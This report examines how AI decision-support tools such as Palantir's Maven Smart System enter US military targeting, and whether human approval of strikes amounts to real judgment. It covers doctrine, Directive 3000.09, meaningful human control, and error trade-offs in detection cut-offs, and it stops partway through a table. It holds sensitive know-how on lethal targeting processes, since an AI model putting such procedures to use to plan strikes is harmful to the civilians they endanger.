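# Where human judgment lies when AI is placed in the middle of military targeting and approval

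## How a strike is approved and where AI enters

Military targeting means choosing what to attack and what to attack it with. In the United States it is a staff process with its own doctrine, databases, boards and lawyers, and many people work on a possible target before anyone fires at it. Since 2017 the Pentagon has been putting artificial intelligence into the middle of that process. Software finds objects in satellite and drone pictures, places them on a map, proposes weapons and helps the staff prepare what a commander reads, but a person still gives the order.

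Much of the public argument about AI in war has concerned weapons that could fire on their own. Software that only helps prepare a human decision drew less attention until the war with Iran. On 28 February 2026, the first day of that war, a US strike hit a school in the town of Minab. When software helps prepare a decision, it is harder to tell who can catch an error, who is relying on whom, and who should answer for the result.

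In this report, a *decision chain* is the series of steps, done by different people and tools, that leads from a possible target to an approved strike. *Mid-chain AI* uses the output of earlier steps and shapes what people see at later ones, but does not give the final approval. The *approving commander* is the person with the authority to order or refuse the strike.

### A warehouse, from first report to order

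In an invented case, a US force is trying to stop rocket attacks on a port, and an analyst notices trucks stopping at night at a warehouse on the edge of a town. Two documents from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, cover what should happen next. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) is the general doctrine on targeting for all the services. *Target Development Standards* (2016) is a longer instruction on how to build and check the file for each target.

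The doctrine has six phases, which may overlap: the commander's objectives, target development, weapons analysis, the commander's decision, execution, and assessment. The warehouse comes in at the second phase. By then the commander has named an objective (stop the rockets), and planners have studied the enemy's rocket force as a system of launchers, fuel stores, supply trucks and roads. A target's value depends on its role in that system. A warehouse holding forty rockets is worth little as a target if the enemy can restock from elsewhere within days.

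The first step is *nomination*, in which somebody puts the warehouse forward as a possible target. (Officers also use the word for a much later request to put a target on the list for a given day's strikes.) The staff opens an electronic folder and records where the warehouse is, what it does for the enemy, what a strike should achieve, what civilian objects are nearby and which reports support each point. A reviewer checks the folder against the standards and sends it back, with reasons, if it falls short. If it passes, the warehouse becomes a candidate target.

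The next step may be *vetting*, a check that the intelligence behind the folder is accurate. The staff asks the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency, which intercepts signals, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery. Each compares the folder with its own reporting and votes to concur, concur with comments, nonconcur, or abstain if it lacks the information to judge. The vote concerns accuracy alone. An agency that believes the warehouse does hold rockets should concur even if it strongly opposes bombing it, and raise that objection in the step after vetting. The normal deadline is ten working days, or 48 hours for an urgent request. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask commands to send about twenty targets at a time. If an agency never replies, the staff may not record an abstention. Someone must tell the commander, or the officer who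 validates targets on the commander's behalf, that the vote is missing.

Vetting is optional. In their 2016 instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that its importance "cannot be overstated" and advised against skipping it. In their 2018 doctrine, they described it as a step for targets that the commander considers easy to mistake or possibly in both military and civilian use. They reasoned that agencies vetting everything would have less time for the risky cases. That is sensible, but the commander has to suspect a problem before the agencies check for one, and a file can be wrong without giving any reason for suspicion. A nonconcur vote from the agencies also does not bind the commander.

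The next step, *validation*, is to decide whether a strike on the warehouse, assuming it holds rockets, would be lawful and would serve the commander's aims. A legal adviser makes a recommendation on the law of war and on the rules of engagement, which are the force's own orders about when it may fire. The joint force commander decides, or delegates the decision to a general or admiral, typically the head of operations. Validation is mandatory, and the warehouse counts as a target only after it. The warehouse then goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if the validating officer has attached a condition, such as a ban on cluster munitions. Officers validate it again nearer the time of the attack, because the rules and the surroundings may have changed.

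Staff also keep a *no-strike list* of places that the law of war or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals, schools, religious sites and embassies. Suppose a clinic two streets from the warehouse is on the list. Planners must work around it unless it loses its protection, which could happen if the enemy put an anti-aircraft gun in its yard. The list helps protect a building only if someone has recorded what the building is and the record is up to date.

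The age of a file therefore matters. Under the 2016 instruction of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, each command with a targeting mission sets a limit on how old the intelligence behind its targets may be. Past that limit, a target comes off the list and should go through vetting and validation again. Within it, staff should keep watching the target but send it back for vetting only if they observe a significant change in its function. If the rockets leave and a furniture business moves in, that rule has no effect until somebody notices. In deliberate planning, the annotated target images need a fresh check only every five years, although in a crisis staff must recheck the relevant ones as fast as they can before operations begin. When the instruction became public, Aftergood, a researcher on government secrecy, picked out its warning, printed in bold type, that careless target development can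 have "negative strategic repercussions" (Aftergood 2016, *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*).

The staff then looks for a weapon by calculating which munition, and how many, would produce the wanted effect, a step called *weaponeering*. The models use the building's size, shape and hardness, and the weapon's range and angle of fall. Trained and certified staff then normally estimate the harm to civilians and civilian property, which US officers call collateral damage estimation. They need a separate estimate for each type of weapon under consideration. A bomb big enough to set off every rocket in the warehouse might also destroy the front of the clinic. The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not allow anyone to decide such a case on the casualty estimate alone, and if the expected harm passes a set threshold, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

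In a planned operation, the warehouse goes onto a draft list of many targets, ranked by priority, which the commander approves, rejects or changes. Targeting staff condense each folder into a brief, and planners work the briefs into a plan. The commander of the air component (or whichever component is to strike) approves the plan before the joint force commander normally hears a summary of it. Orders then go out to the units. During execution, staff should confirm that the target is at the location given in the file and that hitting it still serves the objective.

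*Assessment* follows the strike. Analysts estimate the physical damage, then whether the warehouse can still function, then how its loss has affected the rocket force as a whole. They also compare the weapon's performance with the forecast and recommend whether to strike again. In 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called counting civilian harm an operational imperative but conceded that the existing literature on assessment did not yet include it.

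Officers must follow the doctrine unless the commander judges that exceptional circumstances call for something else. Commands may also tailor how they validate and list targets, as long as officers with the proper authority do it. They may not adjust the requirements of the law of war. Of the ordinary steps, vetting is the only outside check on the facts that a commander may openly skip.

### Targets that turn up during operations

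The warehouse was a planned target, an example of what US officers call *deliberate* targeting. Suppose instead that a drone crew sees a truck leave the warehouse with a launcher on its bed. Striking the truck would be *dynamic* targeting, which usually covers the current 24 hours. The truck may be previously unknown, or it may already be on a target list but not in that day's plan.

The dynamic sequence has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Staff detect something that might be a target (find), identify it and establish its position (fix), and keep it in view (track). The fourth step, target, includes most of the work that took weeks for the warehouse. Officers validate the truck, check it against the no-strike list and the rules of engagement, choose a weapon, estimate the civilian harm and obtain a decision, often while the truck is moving. The Joint Chiefs of Staff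 hold dynamic targets to the same general standard of diligence but accept that staff may know less about them before the strike. When one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, its crew may be able to complete the first five steps with a much shorter approval process.

An urgent vetting request, with its 48-hour limit, is little use against a truck that will be gone in twenty minutes. The force instead depends on positive identification from what people and sensors can observe at the time. The two routes tend to fail differently, because a thorough file on a warehouse can be out of date, while a live picture of a truck may show very little.

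### What the Maven Smart System does

The main AI tool in this process is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 programme to apply AI to drone video that nobody had time to watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, is the fullest public description. Maven is a *decision-support system*, meaning software that sorts, ranks or recommends while a person still formally makes the decision.

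James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said at an event that the Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). At the same event, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited the system with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

CSIS reports that Stanley said in March 2026 that the work from identifying a target to acting on it had previously run through "about eight or nine systems", with people moving detections between them by hand. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports a looser count of "six, eight, ten" by September. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Few people would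 want to return to that, but each transfer between systems put the detection in front of a person who might have noticed something odd about it.

The following description of the warehouse case is based on public accounts from CSIS and from Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, a trade-press analysis. CENTCOM (Central Command) is the US military command for the Middle East.

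| Point in the chain | What Maven does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before nomination | Brings drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents together on one map; Central Command used 179 data sources in 2024 | Reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson, in CSIS |
| Nomination | Marks possible targets in live video with yellow boxes, using computer vision | CSIS |
| Nomination | Compares open sources with classified databases to generate possible targets | Defense One |
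| Weapon matching | Shows which aircraft or other strike assets are near a chosen target, with time to strike, distance and fuel | Public Pentagon demonstrations, in CSIS |
| Weapon matching | Proposes and ranks those assets | CSIS |
| Order to strike | Lets the user send the order from the same screen | Public Pentagon demonstrations, in CSIS |
| Assessment | Displays the effects of the strike through sensor feeds | Public Pentagon demonstrations, in CSIS |

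A Maven user can take a detection from a yellow box on the screen to a selected target, a chosen weapon and an order without leaving the program. Most of these functions find targets or match weapons to them. Neither CSIS nor Defense One describes Maven casting a vetting vote or giving a legal opinion. Those checks could still happen, in Maven or elsewhere, but the published accounts of faster work mainly cover the steps that produce targets, so they do not show that vetting and legal review have also sped up.

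"Validation" has two meanings here. When CSIS writes of "human validation" of the labels that Maven's models attach to images, it means an analyst confirming that the object in the yellow box is a truck. In the targeting process, validation means an officer confirming that a strike on the truck would be lawful and would serve the commander's aims. A person can confirm a label in a second or two without assessing whether a strike would meet either condition.

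The language model has attracted the most attention, and its role is the least clear. Up to and into the war with Iran, the model was Anthropic's Claude, which Palantir connected to Maven through its own software. Defense One treats Claude as an add-on. Maven's data fusion and damage assessment are older than any language model, and in Defense One's account Claude helps coordinate the other modules and simplifies the operator's work, without directly recommending targets. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, described a larger role for language models in Manson's book on the project, which CSIS cites. He said they can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action, and can find patterns over time in thousands of detections.

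Both accounts can be true. A model that never names a target may still affect which of several thousand detections an officer hears about and how they are described. If the staff ask for a summary of activity around the port and the answer leads with the night trucks at the warehouse, the model has influenced the nomination without recommending anything. This influence makes it mid-chain AI, and calling it an "interface" understates its role.

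There is less evidence of how well any of this works than of its existence. Some of what is public comes from Palantir. CSIS reviewed unpublished company documents that list tools for analysing uploaded documents, building assistants and creating functions that run on language models. In a 2023 Palantir video, an analyst asks an assistant about the battlefield and receives proposed courses of action, but the scenario was invented and the capabilities were still planned. A company blog post from March 2026 describes assistants that take in detections from drone sensors and recommend next steps. This material is better evidence of what the company wants to sell than of what a targeting cell does in practice. The Pentagon's own demonstrations are better evidence because they show the buyer using the product, but they don't show how often the yellow box is wrong.

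Claims about speed need the same care. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The CSIS account gives no published measurement to support the figure. CSIS itself writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It supports the speed claim with an Army exercise in which a small cell matched the output of a far larger one, but it gives no error rates to support the claim about rigor.

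Claude's place in the system has been in doubt since early 2026. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the model's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Palantir says its software can work with other companies' models, so the system may well keep the same functions if Claude is replaced.

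### The rule on human judgment and what it leaves out

The main US policy on machines and the use of force is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The text may change, because by July 2026 a White House memorandum had told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days (Tan, 2026, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*). This report discusses the version dated 25 January 2023, which was in force when the war with Iran began.

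What that sentence requires depends mostly on the word "appropriate". The Department of Defense's glossary defines "failure", "operator" and "state transition matrix", but not "judgment" or "appropriate levels". One argument for this vagueness is that a ship's gun with seconds to stop an incoming missile allows a different kind of human control from a bombing plan that a staff has worked on for a month, so one fixed rule would suit one of them badly. But the vagueness also means that nobody can tell from the directive how much judgment a particular strike requires. The directive does not require a human to approve each shot. It also does not ban any type of weapon, though people commonly misread it that way, and Lawfare, a legal and security publication, has tried to correct them. Its main procedural requirement is that senior officials conduct an extra review before the Pentagon develops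 certain autonomous weapons, and another before it fields them.

The definitions determine which systems face that review. An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A *semi-autonomous* one engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The Department of Defense classified weapons as semi-autonomous even if they identify potential targets, cue them to an operator or rank the selected ones, provided that the operator keeps control over the choice of target.

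Maven does several of those things, but it is software on a screen, and the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems. One could argue that a program from which a user can order a strike is in some sense part of the weapon. Maven would then count as semi-autonomous, since a person selects the target. The requirement about human judgment would apply to its design, and it would have to be tested and its users trained, but it would not need the senior review, which is the directive's strictest procedure. On either reading, a tool that only advises does not need that review.

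The officials drew the line there because an advisory tool cannot kill anyone unless a person acts on it, and because reviewers would have too much software to examine if every database and map that informs a strike counted as a weapon. The people who use an advisory tool are still subject to the law of war, the targeting doctrine, and the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, which require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the AI they use. But these rules do not require the kind of review that an autonomous weapon must pass, in which named officials verify, before anyone uses the system, that its design leaves room for human judgment.

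The arrangement therefore depends heavily on the meaning of "selected". In the directive, selecting a target means identifying it for engagement. If a model puts the yellow box around the warehouse, another program ranks the aircraft that could strike it, and an officer looks at the screen and clicks, the officer has kept control over the choice, so the selection is human under the directive's definition. It would be equally human whether the officer had spent a week on the folder or four seconds on the box.

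## What judgment is, and how it differs from approval

An officer who clicks on a yellow box has selected a target in the directive's sense, but may not have judged anything. Senior officers still defend their use of AI by pointing to the human at the end of the process. On 11 March 2026, less than two weeks into the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) reports that he also said AI tools could turn hours or even days of work into seconds. The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* reports that he told a Pentagon briefing in April that humans are "always in the loop".

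Witnesses cast doubt on that assurance on 16 September, telling Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The notice for a congressional hearing on the same day, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), listed "the erosion of meaningful human control" among the concerns. Because a person can approve a strike without judging it, Cooper and the witnesses could both be right.

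### Prediction, calculation, authority and approval

*Judgment* is weighing evidence, values and context to decide what ought to be done when no rule settles it. People can easily confuse it with several things that happen around it, and the example of the warehouse near the port helps show the difference.

Suppose the staff estimates a 90 percent chance that the warehouse holds rockets. Economists call this a *prediction*, meaning that it uses available data to fill in missing information, whether about the present or the future. Somebody must then decide how much destroying the rockets is worth and how bad it would be to destroy a furniture store and kill its night watchman, and more satellite pictures will not settle either question.

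Let *p* be the chance that the rockets are there, *V* the value of destroying them and *C* the harm of hitting the wrong building. Once *V* and *C* have figures, the rest is *calculation*. Striking is better than holding fire, on average, when *pV* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when *p* is greater than *C*/(*V* + *C*). If the staff are 90 percent sure, they should strike when the harm counts for four times the value, because the threshold is 80 percent, but hold fire when it counts for twenty times the value, because the threshold is just over 95 percent. The prediction and the formula are the same in both cases, and only the weight given to the harm differs. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, makes the same distinction. It treats assigning a value to lives and to a military objective as an ethical and military judgment, and describes what follows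 as "fairly simple math".

Real commanders rarely assign such numbers, and the law forbids some strikes whatever the sum. The formula also leaves out one part of judgment, which is noticing that the formula is missing something. Wood and Rebera (2026) stress this part in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, where they describe practical judgment as a trained sensitivity to what matters in a situation, which no rulebook can fully capture. They write that a targeting system may correctly identify enemy fighters who are lawful targets and still miss a reason to hold fire. A drone operator might notice that the men loading the truck are frightened boys with somebody shouting at them.

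Wood and Rebera go further and argue that AI systems cannot have this capacity, since if anyone could codify it, engineers would probably have done so. That step is weaker, because machine learning is useful largely for handling tasks whose rules nobody can write down, and a current language model can produce a passable paragraph on whether to spare the boys. Philosophers have not settled whether that would count as judgment. But the official assurance concerns human judgment, so the relevant question here is whether a human exercised any.

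Psychologists often use "judgment" to mean an expert's estimate of a fact, such as a doctor's opinion about what a shadow on a scan is. Machines do well at this kind of judgment. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout (2005) report that simple statistical rules are at least as reliable as human experts on a wide variety of prediction problems, and usually more so. A commander who overrules a well-tested detector on a hunch about what is under a tarpaulin is making a competing prediction, quite possibly a worse one. The case for human judgment in targeting should therefore not depend on people predicting better than machines.

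*Formal authority* is the right to decide, and it comes with a post. *Approval* is an act that uses that right. A commander has the authority even when not using it, and can approve a file without reading it. An analyst with no authority to order anything may use a good deal of judgment in deciding that three photographs of trucks are not enough to justify nominating a target.

### Cheaper prediction and the value of judgment

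The best-known argument that AI makes people more important in war comes from the economist Avi Goldfarb and the security scholar Jon Lindsay. They made it first in a policy paper, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020), and then in a full article, *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022). They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Herbert Simon made a similar division in 1959, when he split real decisions into values, facts and inferences from the two; they quote him in a part of the article reprinted by the trade site OODA Loop. They use "judgment" to mean specifying payoffs, or saying how good or bad each outcome would be. *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, in The National Interest, gives their everyday example: a machine can forecast rain, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth the bother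 of carrying an umbrella.

Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that as machine learning makes prediction easier, demand for human judgment rises, just as people who buy more bread want more butter. A force that can produce a thousand detections a day needs somebody to decide which ones matter, and why. Goldfarb and Lindsay also argue that people remained necessary when engines and guns mechanised action, and when digital sensors later automated much of the collection of data. Each time, the work moved to another part of the decision. *Prediction Machines*, a US Air Force Academy course page, teaches cadets that prediction combines with human judgment to produce a decision.

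One act of judgment can cover any number of cases, and a machine can do the rest, when somebody can say in advance exactly which action should follow from which condition. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, describes this as "if X then Y" and adds that there must also be plenty of data for telling X from not-X. Supply and administration often come close to meeting these conditions. Strategy does not, because the data are thin and people disagree about the aims. In a third situation, which Goldfarb and Lindsay illustrate with targeting error, the goal is clear but the data are poor, so a machine pursues a well-defined aim on bad information. They see the reverse problem in intelligence and planning, where data are plentiful but the judgments are hard, and they expect people to need a lot of effort to guide and audit the software.

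This is an economic argument with historical support, and the two authors did not measure what happens to a targeting staff after it gets better software. Judgment can become more valuable without anyone supplying more of it. The authors recognise this and warn in their abstract, which is reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Artificial Intelligence Increases the Importance of Humans in War* (2022), that good data and clear judgment may be absent in war.

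The economic model behind the argument has a similar limit. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) models a choice between a safe action, whose payoff is always the same, and a risky one, whose payoff depends on the state of the world. Working out the payoff in each state takes effort. In the model, prediction and judgment support each other "as long as judgment is not too difficult". In targeting, judgment is difficult, and there is no safe action, because holding fire endangers the port if the rockets are real.

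A more basic objection is that prediction and judgment cannot be cleanly separated. Someone has to choose what a model predicts, and that choice is a judgment about what matters. Suppose engineers train a model to find "military storage sites" and use as examples the buildings that officers struck in an earlier war. The model will learn what those officers chose to strike as well as what a warehouse looks like. If the engineers score a missed rocket store and a wrongly flagged school as one error each, they have decided, perhaps without noticing, that the two mistakes are equally bad. The cut-off above which a detection reaches a human, discussed in the next section, also weighs one kind of mistake against the other. Just Security's *The Path to War Is Paved with Obscure Intentions* points to another such choice, when designers decide that a set of past cases represents the world well enough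 to learn from. Decision-makers in a crisis have neither the time nor the inclination to check whether it does.

Language models make prediction even harder to separate from judgment. When Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote their first paper in 2020, military AI typically produced labels for images. A language model can propose a course of action, and that proposal contains a view about which risks are worth running, even if the software produced it by predicting words.

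The objection does less damage to their theory than it first seems, because they acknowledge that people must choose what to predict, and they leave open "who makes the motivating judgments and when". It does damage a popular simplification of the theory, in which the machine supplies neutral facts and the commander adds all the values at the end. Someone at a contractor's office chose some of those values months earlier, and the commander may not know what they were.

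### The official argument, premise by premise

Cooper did not set out an argument, and he had no need to in a short video. But his assurance comforts people only if something like the following is true:

1. A human approves every strike.
2. Whoever approves a strike can refuse it.
3. Whoever can refuse a strike exercises judgment about it.
4. So human judgment governs every strike.

The first premise is probably true, at least of planned strikes. The public evidence for it is mostly statements by the officers in charge, and the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says that officers "supposedly" review every target. The directive does not require this practice, so commanders could change it. The premise is also vague about what one approval covers. In a planned operation, the commander approves a ranked list, and a single signature may cover a hundred buildings.

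US forces had hit more than 5,500 targets by the day of Cooper's video, according to DefenseScoop. Over twelve days, that is about 460 a day, or one every three minutes around the clock. We cannot tell from this rate how long anyone spent on a given target, because many officers work in parallel and planners may have finished some files long before the war. Still, it seems unlikely that one senior officer read them all.

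If "can" means "has permission to", the second premise is true by definition, because a commander without the authority to refuse would not be an approving commander. If it means "is able to in practice", the premise needs evidence, and the most detailed accounts come from Gaza. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) draws on interviews that the magazine +972 conducted with anonymous Israeli sources. One said that the targeting division's output had risen from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and that superiors judged the staff by how many targets they produced. Another said he normally spent about 20 seconds on a target, enough to check that the person the software had marked was a man. These accounts deserve some caution because they are anonymous, but nothing in them suggests that anyone had lost the formal right to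 refuse.

Amoroso and his co-authors, drawing on the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, also point out that an officer who wrongly overrides the system will be blamed personally, while one who follows a bad recommendation can blame the machine. These pressures may not be as strong in a US headquarters. Figures on how many AI-assisted nominations US commanders rejected, and why, would be better evidence than assurances.

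Only the third premise fails outright, because someone can hold a veto without ever thinking about whether to use it. A nightclub doorman can refuse anyone, but he can also let the whole queue in while looking at his phone. A defender might answer that choosing not to look is itself a judgment about how far to trust the people who prepared the file. Sometimes it is, and a stronger form of this answer is discussed below. But a considered decision to trust the staff is a judgment about the staff, and it becomes a judgment about the warehouse only if someone on the staff judged the warehouse.

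Even if all three premises held, "governs" would be too strong a word. A commander with a veto can remove strikes from a list, but cannot use the veto to add a better target that nobody listed or to correct the description of a listed one. E-International Relations' *AI Enabled Decisions* compares a military decision to a recipe, in which replacing nutmeg with chilli powder changes the taste of the dish no matter who eats it. The veto is like the diner's power to send the dish back, which is real but a small part of cooking.

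### Four conditions for exercising judgment

A better version of the third premise would say that a person exercises judgment when they could refuse *for a reason* and have weighed whether there is one. That requires access to the evidence, time, competence, and real power to refuse.

The four requirements come from the literature on *meaningful human control*. The campaign group Article 36 used the phrase in 2013, in the debate on autonomous weapons, to distinguish real human control from perfunctory control. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, without using the phrase, asked that people be able to assess whether such a weapon will attack only lawful targets, and to intervene. Amoroso and colleagues extend the idea to software that only advises. They say people must be able to check whether the system's inferences are true, form a considered view of its recommendations,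 foresee the effects of acting on them, and filter its output. Wood and Rebera reach nearly the same requirements by listing the ways a human in the loop can lack control: understanding the system poorly, being unable to monitor every step, being too slow, or being psychologically unable to intervene. Grouping these requirements under four heads gives an analytical test, not a legal standard.

*Access to the evidence* means being able to see the pictures, intercepts and dates that the summary is based on. The commander does not have to open every image. But if the file reads "active, rockets probable" and the newest picture is four years old, the commander needs some way to find that out, because the picture's age matters more than the description.

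People need enough *time* to look, send back a question and wait for the answer. Amoroso and colleagues use nuclear early warning to show how easily faster software can fail to provide this time. A missile typically arrives within 30 minutes of launch. A system that detects the launch sooner may still give leaders no longer to think, because officers have to verify the alarm, which may take up all the minutes saved. Verification is necessary because even a very accurate system may raise a rare false alarm, and acting on one could be catastrophic. In ordinary targeting, the gain can also disappear if a headquarters uses the hours it saves on each file to process more files. Wood and Rebera suggest treating judgment as a finite resource.

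*Competence* covers the subject, the law and the tool. The tool is the difficult part, because large machine-learning systems are opaque even to the people who build them, and users often cannot know in advance what will cause errors. Competence with such a system therefore consists largely of knowing how it performed in tests and how far current conditions differ from test conditions. A course that teaches officers only how to operate the system does not provide this knowledge. Amoroso and colleagues want training to produce "reflective skepticism" as well as familiarity with the procedure.

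The officer has *real power to refuse* if they can say "no" or "not yet" without first having to prove the file wrong or damaging their career, and if the strike then does not happen.

In an example from Wood and Rebera, a system flags a person as a threat. A security officer reviews the video, sees that the person has no weapon, and does nothing. The officer had all four things the decision required: the footage, time to watch it, the ability to recognise a gun, and the authority to leave the person alone. If the system had shown only the word "threat" and a score of 0.93, the officer would have had the same authority but no basis for a refusal.

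All four conditions can be met to different degrees, and how much is enough depends on the stakes. Meeting them makes judgment possible but doesn't guarantee it. Someone who meets all four may still not bother to think, may defer to the machine out of habit (automation bias, covered in a later section), or may think hard and get it wrong. The conditions also apply to one question at a time, so an image analyst may meet all four for confirming a label and none for validating a strike.

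### Two commanders and the same file

In a hypothetical case, two commanders receive identical files recommending a strike on the warehouse, and both sign.

The analysts who wrote the first commander's file are in the room. She asks how they know the trucks carried rockets. One says a source reported it, the source has been right twice and wrong once, and the shapes under the tarpaulins fit. She asks what else would fit. The analyst hesitates, then says possibly pipes. She thinks about the clinic two streets away, decides the case is still good enough, and signs.

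A system produced the second commander's file. When she asks the same question, her staff read her the sentence on the screen that she has just read. She signs too, although nobody present knows which reports the system used or what it set aside. The contractor's engineers might know, but they are on another continent.

The two approvals look the same on paper, carry the same authority and, if the rockets are there, have the same result. They differ in what would have happened if the file had been wrong. A bad answer from the analyst could have stopped the first strike. In the second room, no question could have brought out a bad answer, so the approval would have come anyway unless the error was visible on the page.

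If the first commander signs without asking anything, she has the means to judge but does not use them, and her approval is no better than the second commander's. If the system lets the second commander open the source reports, see their dates and find out what it discarded, she may be better off than the first, since software is available at any hour and does not get defensive. The important difference is whether somebody can question the work, and having a human author does not guarantee that. Nor does having a chatbot that answers fluently, because a plausible explanation of a recommendation may have little to do with how the system reached it.

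In the hardest variation, the system is more accurate than the analysts. The second commander would then hit fewer wrong buildings over a year while exercising less judgment about each one, and someone who cares only about error rates should prefer her headquarters. But the system is more accurate only about whether the rockets are there, not about whether destroying them is worth the risk to the clinic. If nobody in her headquarters considers that risk, either the system's designers have already decided whether it is acceptable or nobody has.

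### Commanders have always relied on their staff

The strongest defence of the official view is that no commander has ever met a much higher standard than the second standard. Generals do not re-measure photographs, retranslate intercepts and recalculate the blast before giving an order. Under US doctrine, the joint force commander normally hears a summary. Staffs also shaped decisions long before AI. E-International Relations describes the decision support matrix used by the Army and Marine Corps, essentially a spreadsheet that lists in advance which events should prompt which command decisions.

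A commander cannot see inside an analyst's head either. Analysts have hunches and tidy up their reasons afterwards, and a commander trusts them because of their training, certificates and record. Trusting a system that has passed stricter tests looks like the same kind of reliance, and Bishop and Trout give some grounds for preferring the system on factual questions. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the hope that, "in a perfect world", people would hand over technical detail and spend more time on larger choices, such as whether an operation complies with the law of war.

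Much of this is right. Every army in history would fail a test that required commanders to redo their staff's work, so the four conditions require only that commanders be able to question it. But the comparison with human staff also raises two problems for the official view.

A commander's trust in an analyst rests on a track record built over months of questions and answers, and the analyst is still the same person at the end. Software changes faster. Wood and Rebera note that developers may retrain a model within months or weeks, before anyone has fully reviewed the old version, and Palantir says its system can run on other companies' models. A commander may therefore be trusting a system because of the track record of an earlier version or a different model.

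The defence that commanders may rely on their staff also changes the claim. If they may do so because the staff have weighed the evidence, then much of the judgment was in the staff's work all along, and that work was the reason to trust the commander's signature. When software takes over the work, the commander can sign exactly as before, but the reason for trusting the signature may be gone. The Army War College's *From Reliability to Fit* argues similarly that, for AI that recommends actions, the critical question is about the whole system of people and machines, and a model's reliability in isolation does not answer it. To defend the official view on these grounds, the Pentagon would have to show who, below the commander, still weighs the evidence.

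## Decisions made before a reviewer sees the target

Some of that weighing happens before anyone opens a file. Somebody decides which kinds of people and buildings count as targets, how high the software must score a potential target before staff see it, and how many files each reviewer gets in a shift. Reviewers inherit these choices and rarely revisit them. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, a law article on Israel's reported use of AI in Gaza, Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue that software that helps to identify, select and nominate targets can constrain or even exclude human involvement in legally significant decisions.

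### Categories, rankings and omissions

Suppose the force defending the port defines its targets as buildings where the enemy stores rockets. To nominate the warehouse, an analyst then needs evidence that it holds rockets. If headquarters widens the definition to buildings that support the rocket force, the analyst can also nominate the garage that services the trucks, and perhaps the bakery that feeds the crews, even though nobody has learned anything new about either building. A careful reviewer will correctly find that the garage fits the definition. The law of war limits how far headquarters can stretch the definition, but whether the garage falls within those limits is arguable.

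Real target categories can be just as loose. The Arms Control Association reports that the White House's tally of targets in Iran included 1,450 from the "industrial base", a category that could cover a missile factory or the firm that makes its screws.

A ranking can keep a site from being reviewed without anyone rejecting it. If software lists 400 sites around the port and the staff have time to build folders on only the first 50, the warehouse gets a folder if it ranks 12th but not if it ranks 51st. Its rank depends on what the designers told the software to count, such as distance from the port or the date of the latest report. According to the Arms Control Association, Maven with Claude added could rank targets by strategic importance and, after a strike, use the damage reports to produce new lists within minutes. This saves a lot of sorting, but officers can reasonably disagree about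 strategic importance, and they have less reason to argue about it when the list arrives already ranked.

Omissions are the hardest errors to catch because a reviewer doesn't see a rocket store that the software missed or a fact about the warehouse that it left out of the summary.

### Choosing the cut-off

In an invented example, software scores 100,000 people in a city for how likely each is to be a fighter, and 2,000 of them are. Replacing a strict cut-off with a loose one raises the share of fighters found from 60 to 90 percent, but it also raises the share of everyone else wrongly flagged from 0.5 to 2 percent.

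| | Strict cut-off | Loose cut-off | Added by loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 1,200 | 1,800 | 600 |
| Others wrongly flagged | 490 | 1,960 | 1,470 |
| Total flagged | 1,690 | 3,760 | 2,070 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 29% | 52% | 71% |
| Fighters missed | 800 | 200 | |

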